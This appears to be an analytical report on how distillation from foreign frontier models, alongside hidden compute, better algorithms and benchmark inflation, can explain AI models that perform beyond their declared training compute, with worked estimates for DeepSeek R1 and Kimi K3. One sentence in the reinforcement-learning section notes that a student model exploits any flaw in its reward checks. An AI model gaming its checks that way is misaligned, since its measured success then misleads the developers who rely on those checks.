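# Distillation from foreign frontier models as an explanation for unexpectedly capable AI

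## What distillation is and why it confuses estimates of training compute

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Developers everywhere use it to make cheaper models, and most of that use is uncontroversial. But distillation makes it harder for governments and outside researchers to infer from a model's performance how much computing power its developer used.

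Suppose a state declares that it used 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its best model, but the model performs like models trained with five times as many. One possible explanation is that the state has undeclared computing power, which is serious if it has agreed to a limit or if other states restrict the chips it can buy. Another is that its developers trained the model on answers collected from a stronger foreign one. In that case, the declaration could be accurate even though the declared operations don't fully explain the performance, because part of the computation took place in another developer's data centre.

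Something close to this happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, against 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that the o1 figure is a guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little compute in the later stages of training. Investors at the time had only DeepSeek's claim to have matched famous rivals at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, still lost more market value in one day than any company before it, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, and unnamed sources alleged that DeepSeek had distilled o1 without permission.

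### Compute and the stages of training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some developers publish the figure. When they don't, outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, the running time and an assumed rate of use. For example, an academic team reported training RoseTTAFold, a model of protein structure, on 64 chips for four weeks. Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 30 per cent of capacity and estimated the training compute at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

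Known compute is the training compute that a developer has declared or that outsiders can estimate from published facts in this way. Hidden compute is training compute that a state or developer has used but not declared, and that outsiders have not counted. The capability gap is the amount by which a model's measured capability exceeds what its known compute predicts, expressed as a multiple of compute:

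capability gap = (compute that normally goes with the measured capability) ÷ (known compute)

For the imagined state above, the capability gap is 5. This gap is a ratio, whereas a lag is the number of months by which one country's models trail another's. A country can have a long lag and a large capability gap at once.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers spend their compute. Pretraining comes first and uses the most compute. The developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so that it learns general patterns of language and fact. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model to reproduce example answers, written by people or generated by a teacher model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts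 a task and the training procedure rewards successful attempts, such as code that passes its tests.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before the final answer. Traces are valuable training material, and providers often hide them from users.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, so anyone with enough hardware can run it privately. A closed model stays on the provider's machines, and customers use it through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A request and its reply make up one exchange, and providers measure suspected extraction by the number of exchanges.

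### Two meanings of one word

The term "distillation" goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, by three Google researchers (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). They wanted to keep the accuracy of an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, without the expense of running every model for every user. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a single small model could learn what an ensemble had learned. The 2015 paper gave a more general method.

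The method rests on the fact that an image classifier produces a probability for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A picture of a BMW may have only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of passing for a carrot. Ordinary training gives the model only the right label and throws this information away. Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. Because the interesting probabilities are often minute, they first flattened the distribution. If zᵢ is the raw score that a network gives to answer i, its probability is

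qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising T brings the probabilities closer together, so that the small ones carry more weight in training. Teacher and student use the same high temperature during the transfer, and the student goes back to a temperature of 1 afterwards.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. After they corrected one setting that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like for the smaller network to recognise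 one. Distillation gave a similar result in speech recognition on a commercial scale. Averaging ten models raised accuracy on short frames of sound from 58.9 to 61.1 per cent, and one distilled model reached 60.8.

Most people now use "distillation" to mean a cruder method, in which a developer sends questions to a strong model, saves the replies and trains its own model to produce similar text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by the researcher Nathan Lambert, prefers the term "synthetic data" and notes that the 2015 technique is impossible through an API because the provider does not expose the probabilities the student would have to match. Epoch AI also calls the current usage an abuse of terminology but adopts it, as nearly everyone has. The broad sense, training on another model's outputs in any form, is more useful to an analyst because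 both methods can make a student more capable than its own compute would predict.

Whether the teacher model is closed or open-weight affects what evidence an analyst can hope to find. A developer that distils a closed model has to request every answer through the provider's systems, which may keep a record. A developer that distils an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, read the full probabilities, and leave no record with anyone else.

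### Whose outputs

Laboratories routinely distil their own models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post in which Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors of distilling its Claude models, acknowledges that the method is legitimate and that frontier developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions for their customers. Lambert attributes much of the strength of one mid-sized Claude model, at a time when it outperformed its larger counterpart, to good internal distillation from the larger model. Google, OpenAI and Amazon sell distillation as a service.

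The dispute is about using someone else's model without authorisation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or under an open model's permissive licence. Adversarial distillation, as the brief uses the term, typically involves covert or indirect access and often breaches the provider's terms. The US government makes much the same distinction. In a July 2026 statement, Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, praised legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation and condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at proprietary American technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

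Whether the distillation was permitted hardly matters for an estimate of compute. A student that learned from a foreign open-weight model within its licence can be more capable than its known compute would suggest, just like one that learned through false accounts. Distillation also doesn't require large resources. Quanta Magazine reports that a university group at Berkeley used it to train a reasoning model called Sky-T1 for less than $450, with results similar to those of a much larger open model. Permission matters to the analyst mainly because it affects what developers will disclose. A developer with a licence can name its teacher in a technical report, while one that broke a provider's terms has a strong reason not to.

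### What else could explain the gap

Distillation is one of four candidate explanations for unexpectedly capable AI. It confuses estimates of training compute because they count only the student's operations. They leave out the operations another company used to train the teacher and generate its answers. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone", which is almost literally true for a developer that has money but cannot buy enough chips. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, three US agencies made the same objection in September 2026 to DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million, arguing that it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

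Of the possible explanations for an unexpectedly capable model, hidden compute worries governments most. A developer might smuggle chips past export controls or rent them from a cloud company abroad, and Epoch AI names both as ways Chinese laboratories could keep adding to their supply. Lambert thinks getting access to a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors and setting them up. That is a reason to consider distillation early, though a determined state could both distill models and smuggle chips.

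A developer may also have better algorithms, either its own or copied. DeepSeek has published several methods that make models more efficient at storing information and learning from rewards. Copying can be quick. Within months of o1's release, several laboratories had built reasoning models, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI doubts that inventing or copying algorithms favours laboratories with little compute over those with a lot, because the latter also have talented researchers and can read the same papers. If Epoch AI is right, better algorithms alone will seldom explain a large gap. But its argument is about what usually happens, so a breakthrough remains possible in a particular case.

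Finally, benchmark scores may overstate a model's ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a developer can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks or train it, deliberately or by accident, on the questions themselves. Bengio and colleagues list such contamination among the reasons why test results give limited insight into real performance. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes the laboratories look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. In July 2026 the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model in its own model, Kimi K3. Axios reports that in the same week British and American government institutes jointly found K3 significantly less capable in cyber operations than other frontier models. That result is consistent with K3 having inflated scores in other fields.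 It is equally consistent with Moonshot having collected a teacher model's answers on other subjects, or never having trained K3 for cyber work.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Researchers often express the value of a technique as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement. If the factors act independently, they multiply. A sixfold gap might consist of a factor of 2 from distillation, 1.5 from better algorithms and 2 from undeclared chips, with no part of it due to inflated test scores. In practice the factors probably interact. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are more likely than others to do well on particular benchmarks and disappoint elsewhere. Anthropic maintains that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. If so, evidence of distillation may also be weak evidence of access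 to compute.

### Mimic and mask

This leads to two opposite errors. The state in the earlier example declared 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has a capability gap of 5. If the declaration is honest and distillation supplied the whole factor, the model performs as well as it would have with another 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared training. Distillation in this case *mimics* hidden compute by producing the same gap, so an honest state comes under suspicion.

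Now suppose the scores are the same, but the state used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times what it declared, and distillation supplied only the remaining factor of about 1.7. Investigators find sound proof of the distillation and attribute the whole gap to it. Distillation then *masks* the hidden compute, which they miss because they never checked how much of the gap distillation could explain. A rule that clears a state as soon as investigators find traces of a teacher model would protect honest states whose distillation looks like hidden compute, but it would also give dishonest states an easy way to hide compute.

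Observers can also mistake the effects of distillation for better algorithms. Anthropic argues that people who cannot see the extraction take rapid Chinese progress as proof that innovation has defeated export controls, when the progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has an interest in this question because it supports those controls and says it is a victim of the extraction. Lambert does not dispute that extraction took place, but he does not think it is a crucial factor in what the Chinese laboratories achieve after pretraining. They disagree about how much distillation contributes, and the more it contributes, the less of a capability gap is left for hidden compute to explain.

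An analyst therefore starts by measuring the gap, with its margin of error, and then estimates the largest factor that distillation could plausibly contribute. The analyst next examines the accusations and the access records behind them, which are a provider's logs of accounts, payments, network addresses and requests. Tests on the model then cover its self-identification (the name or maker it gives when a user asks, sometimes wrongly) and its fingerprints, the measurable regularities in its outputs that help identify a teacher. The analyst can judge only after these steps whether hidden compute is needed to explain the rest of the gap, and which declarations or inspections would settle the question.

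## Measuring how far a model exceeds its known compute

To measure a capability gap, an analyst estimates the model's known compute and chooses reference models whose compute and test scores are public. The analyst then uses them to estimate how much compute the model's score would normally have required when the model was released, and divides that by the known compute. For DeepSeek's R1, this ratio is usually about 10. Changing the reference model can lower it to just over 1 or raise it to almost 90, so analysts should always give a range with any single figure.

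### Counting the operations

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text used to train it, a rule of thumb gives the training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. As a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. This count leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing each token with the earlier ones in a long text.

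Only active parameters count because many recent models divide their parameters into groups, called experts, and use a few groups for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026), and it shares this design with V3, the base model on which DeepSeek built it. DeepSeek gives V3's training text as 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation is therefore

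6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute for the March 2025 update of V3. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than the estimate for OpenAI's o1, so they would conclude that R1 had no capability gap.

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, according to Stanford's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, which allows a check on the figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) takes the H800's top speed as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and assumes that developers achieve 15 to 35 per cent of it in pretraining. At top speed, DeepSeek's hours would produce 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so 3.3 × 10²⁴ implies a rate of 33 per cent. DeepSeek ran much of the training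 in a faster, less precise number format, and the rate is 22 per cent at the top speed that Denain and Wu use for that format. Both rates are plausible, but the check can't rule out a false declaration, because a developer that understated its tokens could understate its hours to match.

Compute used after pretraining is the least certain part of the count. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate many attempts at each problem, and developers seldom publish how many. Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves only about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for turning V3 into R1.

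### R1, o1 and the pace of progress

The usual reference for R1 is o1, and Epoch AI's speculative 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that model gives the gap of ten. But R1 came out later, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. The analyst has to take this progress out:

remaining gap = (reference compute ÷ known compute) ÷ rᵗ

Here t is the number of years between the two models and r is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, about four months before R1. Estimates of r vary widely, and values of 3, 6 and 60 roughly cover the range. At 3× a year, four months of progress accounts for a factor of 1.4 and leaves a factor of 6.9 unexplained. The unexplained factor is 5.5 at 6× a year and 2.6 at 60×.

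The result also depends on the starting date. The three rates leave 9.0, 8.5 and 6.8 if we count from December 2024, when OpenAI released the finished o1. September is the better choice because OpenAI already had the basic method when it released o1-preview that month. It must have had the method for some time before that, so even four months may be too short.

A more serious problem is that some measured rates of progress may already include distillation. Researchers can exclude it by running old and new training methods side by side on the same data. But if they compare how much compute successive released models needed to reach the same score, they measure everything the developers did, including any training on other models' outputs. For example, Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, at 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost the same as R1, but it scores about six points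 higher on Epoch AI's capability index. Some of that improvement came from better algorithms. If the American accusations against Moonshot are right, some also came from training on Claude's outputs.

Developers' own efficiency figures can also include gains from distillation. In *Kimi K3*, the announcement of its July 2026 model, Moonshot AI claims about 2.5 times better "overall scaling efficiency" than Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. Moonshot credits this to structural changes "together with refined training and data recipes", and a data recipe could include a teacher's answers. A claim about one component is easier to interpret. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that, in Moonshot's experiments, a new way of connecting a model's layers matched the standard design with 20 per cent less training compute. This is a 1.25-fold efficiency gain that doesn't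 come from distillation.

If the 60× rate already includes distillation, the factor of 2.6 left for R1 is what remains after accounting for both better algorithms and distillation. An analyst who then divided by a further factor of 3 for distillation would count it twice, get 0.9, and conclude that nothing was left to explain. This mistake always makes hidden compute look less likely. Analysts can avoid it by using a rate that excludes distillation or, if none is available, by treating algorithms and distillation as a single factor.

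### Turning a score into compute

So far the calculation has treated R1 as o1's equal. To check that, an analyst needs a common scale, and the most useful one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the capability at which a model scores 50 per cent, and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point. A model with capability C should then score about

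1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D)))

on that benchmark. Epoch AI fits C, D and s for all models and benchmarks at once, so two models can be compared even if they have not taken exactly the same tests.

In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, R1 scores 139.7 (90 per cent interval 137.3 to 140.8) and o1 scores 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7). The intervals don't quite overlap, so R1 was probably the weaker model, and the gap of ten is therefore too high.

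Correcting R1's gap for o1's higher score requires a conversion rate between ECI points and compute. Two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 give a rough rate, since the same company built both at about the same time. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while gpt-oss-120b scores 140.7 and used 4.9 × 10²⁴. GPT-5 therefore scored 9.3 points higher with 13.5 times the compute, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, o1's three-point lead over R1 corresponds to 2.3 times the compute, which reduces R1's gap from a factor of 10 to 4.4. Adjusting for four months of progress reduces it further, to between 1.1 and 3.0.

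A trend line based on only two models is unreliable, and Epoch AI marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative. OpenAI may also have trained gpt-oss-120b on the outputs of its own larger models. If so, gpt-oss-120b scores higher than it would from its compute alone, and any gap measured against it is too small.

Even if the line were exact, uncertainty in the scores would considerably change the estimates. Kimi K2 Thinking scores 146.1, which on this line would take 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5.3 times its known compute. That multiple ranges from 2.7 to 7.7 across the 90 per cent interval for its score, 143.6 to 147.5. Three months of progress would reduce the central estimate to 4.0 if the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 3 each year, or to 1.9 if it falls by a factor of 60.

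The choice of reference model makes a larger difference still. Here is R1, with its 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its score of 139.7, set against four models with similar scores and no adjustment for dates:

| Reference model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | R1's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ (a guess) | 142.7 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 | 8 |
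| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.7 | 1.2 |

Grok 3 is a bad reference because xAI seems to have gotten little capability from the compute it used. Epoch AI considers the model probably inefficient for its size. gpt-oss-120b is a problem because it came out more than six months after R1, when the same score needed less compute. Adjusting for that raises the gap from 1.2× to 2.2× if the compute needed falls 3× a year, and to 11× if it falls 60× a year. A good reference set contains several models released within a few months of the suspected model, from developers that had no need to distill from a foreign model.

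Such models are scarce because the leading American companies rarely publish their compute. Epoch AI lists it as unknown for most of the recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some of the available figures come from benchmark scores, which are what the analyst wants to explain, so using them as a reference is circular. Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models this way, including GPT-4o, for a January 2025 study of compute trends. The o1 figure may have the same weakness, because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

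Post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, can also raise a score while barely changing the compute that outsiders count. Epoch AI lists 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for both the April 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the July reasoning version. The July version scores about five points higher, which corresponds to a factor of 4 in compute on the OpenAI line. Alibaba may have found better methods, used a stronger teacher's answers or used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning that outsiders couldn't count. The gap measures the improvement but doesn't show which of these caused it.

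### What the $5.6 million covers

The best-known figure about DeepSeek is a cost of $5.576 million, calculated by multiplying V3's 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to Stanford, DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, so the run would have taken about eight weeks. The figure covers V3's pretraining, its extension to longer texts and its post-training. It excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek's technical report acknowledged. It also excludes the training that turned V3 into R1, since V3 came out first. The figure doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek had. DeepSeek could have repeated the run six times in a year on the declared cluster alone, and outside estimates in early 2025 put the company's whole fleet in the tens of thousands of chips.

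Final training runs can account for a small share of what a developer spends on computing for research and development. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose this spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models made up 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data.

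If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, V3's $5.6 million would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million spent on research computing. This estimate is loose because the shares have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

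This omission does not distort the capability gap as long as the analyst counts only final runs in both the numerator and the denominator. It matters more when a state declares its compute, because a state that honestly declared only its final runs might be reporting a tenth to a quarter of what its developers spent on research computing. An inspector who then found other chips in use would not have found a secret training run. A declaration therefore has to specify which computing it includes.

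Distillation also makes research spending harder to compare. When a developer generates training data with its own teacher model, its research spending includes the cost of the computing. If it collects answers from a foreign provider's model instead, it pays only for access, and it may also need fewer experiments of its own because the answers show what works. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax's high share of spending on final training runs is consistent with this, since Anthropic accuses MiniMax of taking more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But they consider the evidence inconclusive, because Z.ai also trails the frontier and its share is close to OpenAI's.

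The three US agencies are right in principle to criticise V3's $5.6 million cost figure for leaving out distilled data, but the dates weaken their case against V3. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reports their list of DeepSeek's targets. Most of the models on it came out after V3 and R1, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Of the models listed, only some of the GPT-4 variants existed in December 2024, when V3 was released. The others could have contributed to DeepSeek's later updates, but not to V3.

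### The American lead and Kimi K3

Newspapers usually measure China's position by the lag, because release dates are public and compute often isn't. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier on the ECI by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September, with a 90 per cent interval of 154.7 to 159.7. Its American rivals that summer were Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. K3's score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in February and March, so its lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

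Other estimates of the lag are similar. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert estimates three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine before K3. The lag may have grown since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI report that puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

A capability gap can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that from late 2021 to January 2025, the compute behind the largest training runs grew by a factor of 2.9 a year in China and 4.8 a year elsewhere. If Chinese models stayed the same number of months behind while compute grew at those rates, their capability gap would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year. More recently, Epoch AI found that the difference in training compute grew only modestly, and it guesses that the difference in total compute hardly changed.

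The lag also depends on which tests are used. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of these benchmarks cover vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks done with tools), and that none covers cyber operations, biology or serious mathematics. K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. scaling01 calculates a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the weight.

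That difference of more than three months equals about four ECI points at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, which corresponds to a factor of 3 in compute on the OpenAI line. The choice of benchmarks alone could therefore triple K3's apparent capability gap, measured in compute. Whether Moonshot tuned the model to particular benchmarks is a separate question that requires other tests.

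There appears to be no published estimate of K3's training compute, but people have still drawn conclusions about it. In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3*, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, judges the results "impossible to explain through distillation alone". Dylan Patel of the chip analysts SemiAnalysis credits a talented team, but adds that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, a possible source of hidden compute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, doubts there is much to explain. He thinks distillation from Claude played a part, but that K3's practical performance, as opposed to its benchmark scores, is about what he would expect from a Kimi model of its size.

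A rough calculation shows why outsiders can't settle this. Moonshot AI says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. If Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, the rule gives about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Twice as many tokens would double the compute and halve the gap. An estimate on the LessWrong page for Mowshowitz's essay assumed 65 billion active parameters, which would understate the compute and overstate the gap by a factor of 1.6.

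The numerator, the compute needed to reach K3's score, is even less certain. OpenAI has not disclosed the compute behind GPT-5.3 Codex or GPT-5.4 Pro, so the nearest models can't serve as references. Extending the August 2025 line to K3's score gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods of that time. If efficiency improved 3× a year, eleven months of progress would reduce this to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for a gap of about 19×. At 6× a year the gap is about 10×, and at 60× a year it is 1.1×. Depending on the rate assumed, explaining K3 could require a large hidden cluster or a very good teacher, or neither.

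## How training on another model's outputs saves compute

Training on a teacher model's outputs saves compute because finding a good answer takes much more compute than learning from an existing one. When a model solves a hard problem after hundreds of failed attempts, the failures use almost all the compute, but a student needs to see only the successful attempt. Teacher outputs also replace work that developers would otherwise pay people to do, such as writing solutions, inventing exercises and marking attempts. The student's gain depends partly on whether its developer can see the teacher's probabilities or only its text.

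### Matching probabilities and copying text

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, c, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. If the developer can read the teacher's probability q(a | c) for every possible next token a, it can train the student's probabilities p(a | c) to match. The loss at one position is then

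L(probabilities) = −Σₐ q(a | c) log p(a | c)

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that this loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match exactly. This is the 2015 soft-target method applied to each token. Hinton and colleagues got better results by adding a small term for the correct answer, because a small student can't match the teacher perfectly and does better if it errs towards the correct answer.

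A developer that has only the teacher's reply y₁, y₂, … to a prompt x uses a different loss:

L(text) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training on another model's outputs uses the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, but a teacher model writes the training text instead of a human. Kim and Rush applied this to machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They had a trained teacher translate the source sentences, then trained the student on those translations. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible translation, but there are too many to list. *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) shows the usual shortcut, which replaces the sum over all possible translations with the teacher's single most likely output.

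*On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, says that training on the teacher's text pursues the same objective as training on its probabilities, given enough samples. But each token of text carries much less information than the probabilities behind it. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 70 per cent, "so" 25 per cent and "suppose" 5 per cent. Training on the probabilities uses all three numbers at once, while training on text uses only the word that was sampled, probably "therefore". A developer would need about 475 samples from the same point to estimate the 5 per cent to within one percentage point, and a long reply has thousands of such points.

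Commercial interfaces usually return only text, so their customers have to use the second loss. Providers have an obvious reason to withhold the probabilities, and the full set is also unwieldy, with a billion numbers for a 10,000-token reply and a vocabulary of 100,000. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this signal as "trivial to write down and expensive to serve", even for a developer that owns its teachers. Matching probabilities directly also requires teacher and student to share a vocabulary, whereas text can be split into whatever tokens the student uses.

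### What the outputs replace

Before pretraining, developers can use a teacher model to rate web pages, remove junk or rewrite muddled pages more clearly. Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly harmless work of this kind, in which a model processes a large amount of text to produce a small amount of good training material. Cleaner text may let the student learn as much from fewer tokens, but the processing takes a lot of compute. Lambert's team used millions of chip-hours on an American government supercomputer, plus donated cloud credits, to make synthetic data for its open model Olmo 3. A developer that buys similar work through an API saves its own chips for other uses.

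In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher model supplies answers and, where the developer can get them, reasoning traces. Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, compares this with the data Western laboratories buy from Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay specialists in fields such as medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. He describes these laboratories as distilling from humans. A teacher model produces much the same material faster and far more cheaply. Beren adds that China has plenty of experts who could write such material, so a laboratory that lost its teacher would face higher costs and delays but could carry on.

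For *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to choose the questions, the teacher and the method of selection. Their final dataset has 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science. Asking the teacher the same question 16 times worked about as well as finding more questions, so a limited supply of good questions can produce a much larger dataset.

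A teacher can also write the tasks for reinforcement learning, which problem-setters and programmers would otherwise have to write. Each task needs a problem and a reliable way to check the answer, such as a set of tests for a program. Guha and colleagues found that questions written by a language model taught mathematics as well as the best human-written set, but they tested this only for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is more demanding, because a student will exploit any flaw in the checks. Beren thinks varied tasks that resist such cheating, and checks without random errors, are harder to obtain than the first example answers.

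Finally, the teacher can grade the student's attempts. Programs can check arithmetic or code, but an essay or a legal argument needs a judge, and a teacher working from a marking scheme can replace paid human raters. Eight attempts at each of 100,000 prompts would need 800,000 grades, and repeating the prompts several times would need millions. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that graders are messy and that the strongest closed models cost too much for this job. He thinks developers get most of the benefit from example answers.

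### The price of one correct trace

A student model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts needs, on average, 1,000 attempts to produce one correct trace, and there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 1,000 contain none. A teacher model that succeeds half the time produces a correct trace in about two attempts.

By the rule in the previous section, generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. A student with 37 billion active parameters, the size of R1, uses 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate one attempt of 10,000 tokens. Finding one correct trace for each of 100,000 such problems would take 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, about an eighth of the compute that Epoch AI's estimates imply was used to turn V3 into R1. If the developer uses the teacher instead, it makes about 200,000 requests and generates no traces itself. It then trains on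 the 100,000 correct traces, which takes only 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and would take the same compute whichever model generated them.

Only part of this saving is a real reduction in compute, and the rest is compute shifted to the teacher's provider. If the teacher needs ten times as much compute per attempt as the student, its two attempts use as much as 20 of the student's, so finding the trace still takes 50 times less compute overall. The student's total omits the compute for the teacher's two attempts because the provider supplies it.

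The saving is large only for problems the student rarely solves. If the student already succeeds once in four attempts, using the teacher only reduces four attempts to two, which is hardly worth the effort. A developer that keeps every student attempt with the right answer may also be collecting lucky guesses with bad reasoning. For example, answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is doing no better than blind guessing.

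The student's developer must also be able to recognise the one correct attempt among 1,000. With a good teacher, checking matters less. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out wrong answers, and none was clearly better than training on all the answers. A teacher is therefore most useful in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically.

### Why reinforcement learning starts faster

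In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training procedure reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of eight. A student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have a success in fewer than 1 per cent of its groups, and the compute used on the rest would teach it nothing. If fine-tuning on a teacher's traces first raises the success rate to 20 per cent, 83 per cent of groups contain a success, and the student can learn from most of the problems it attempts.

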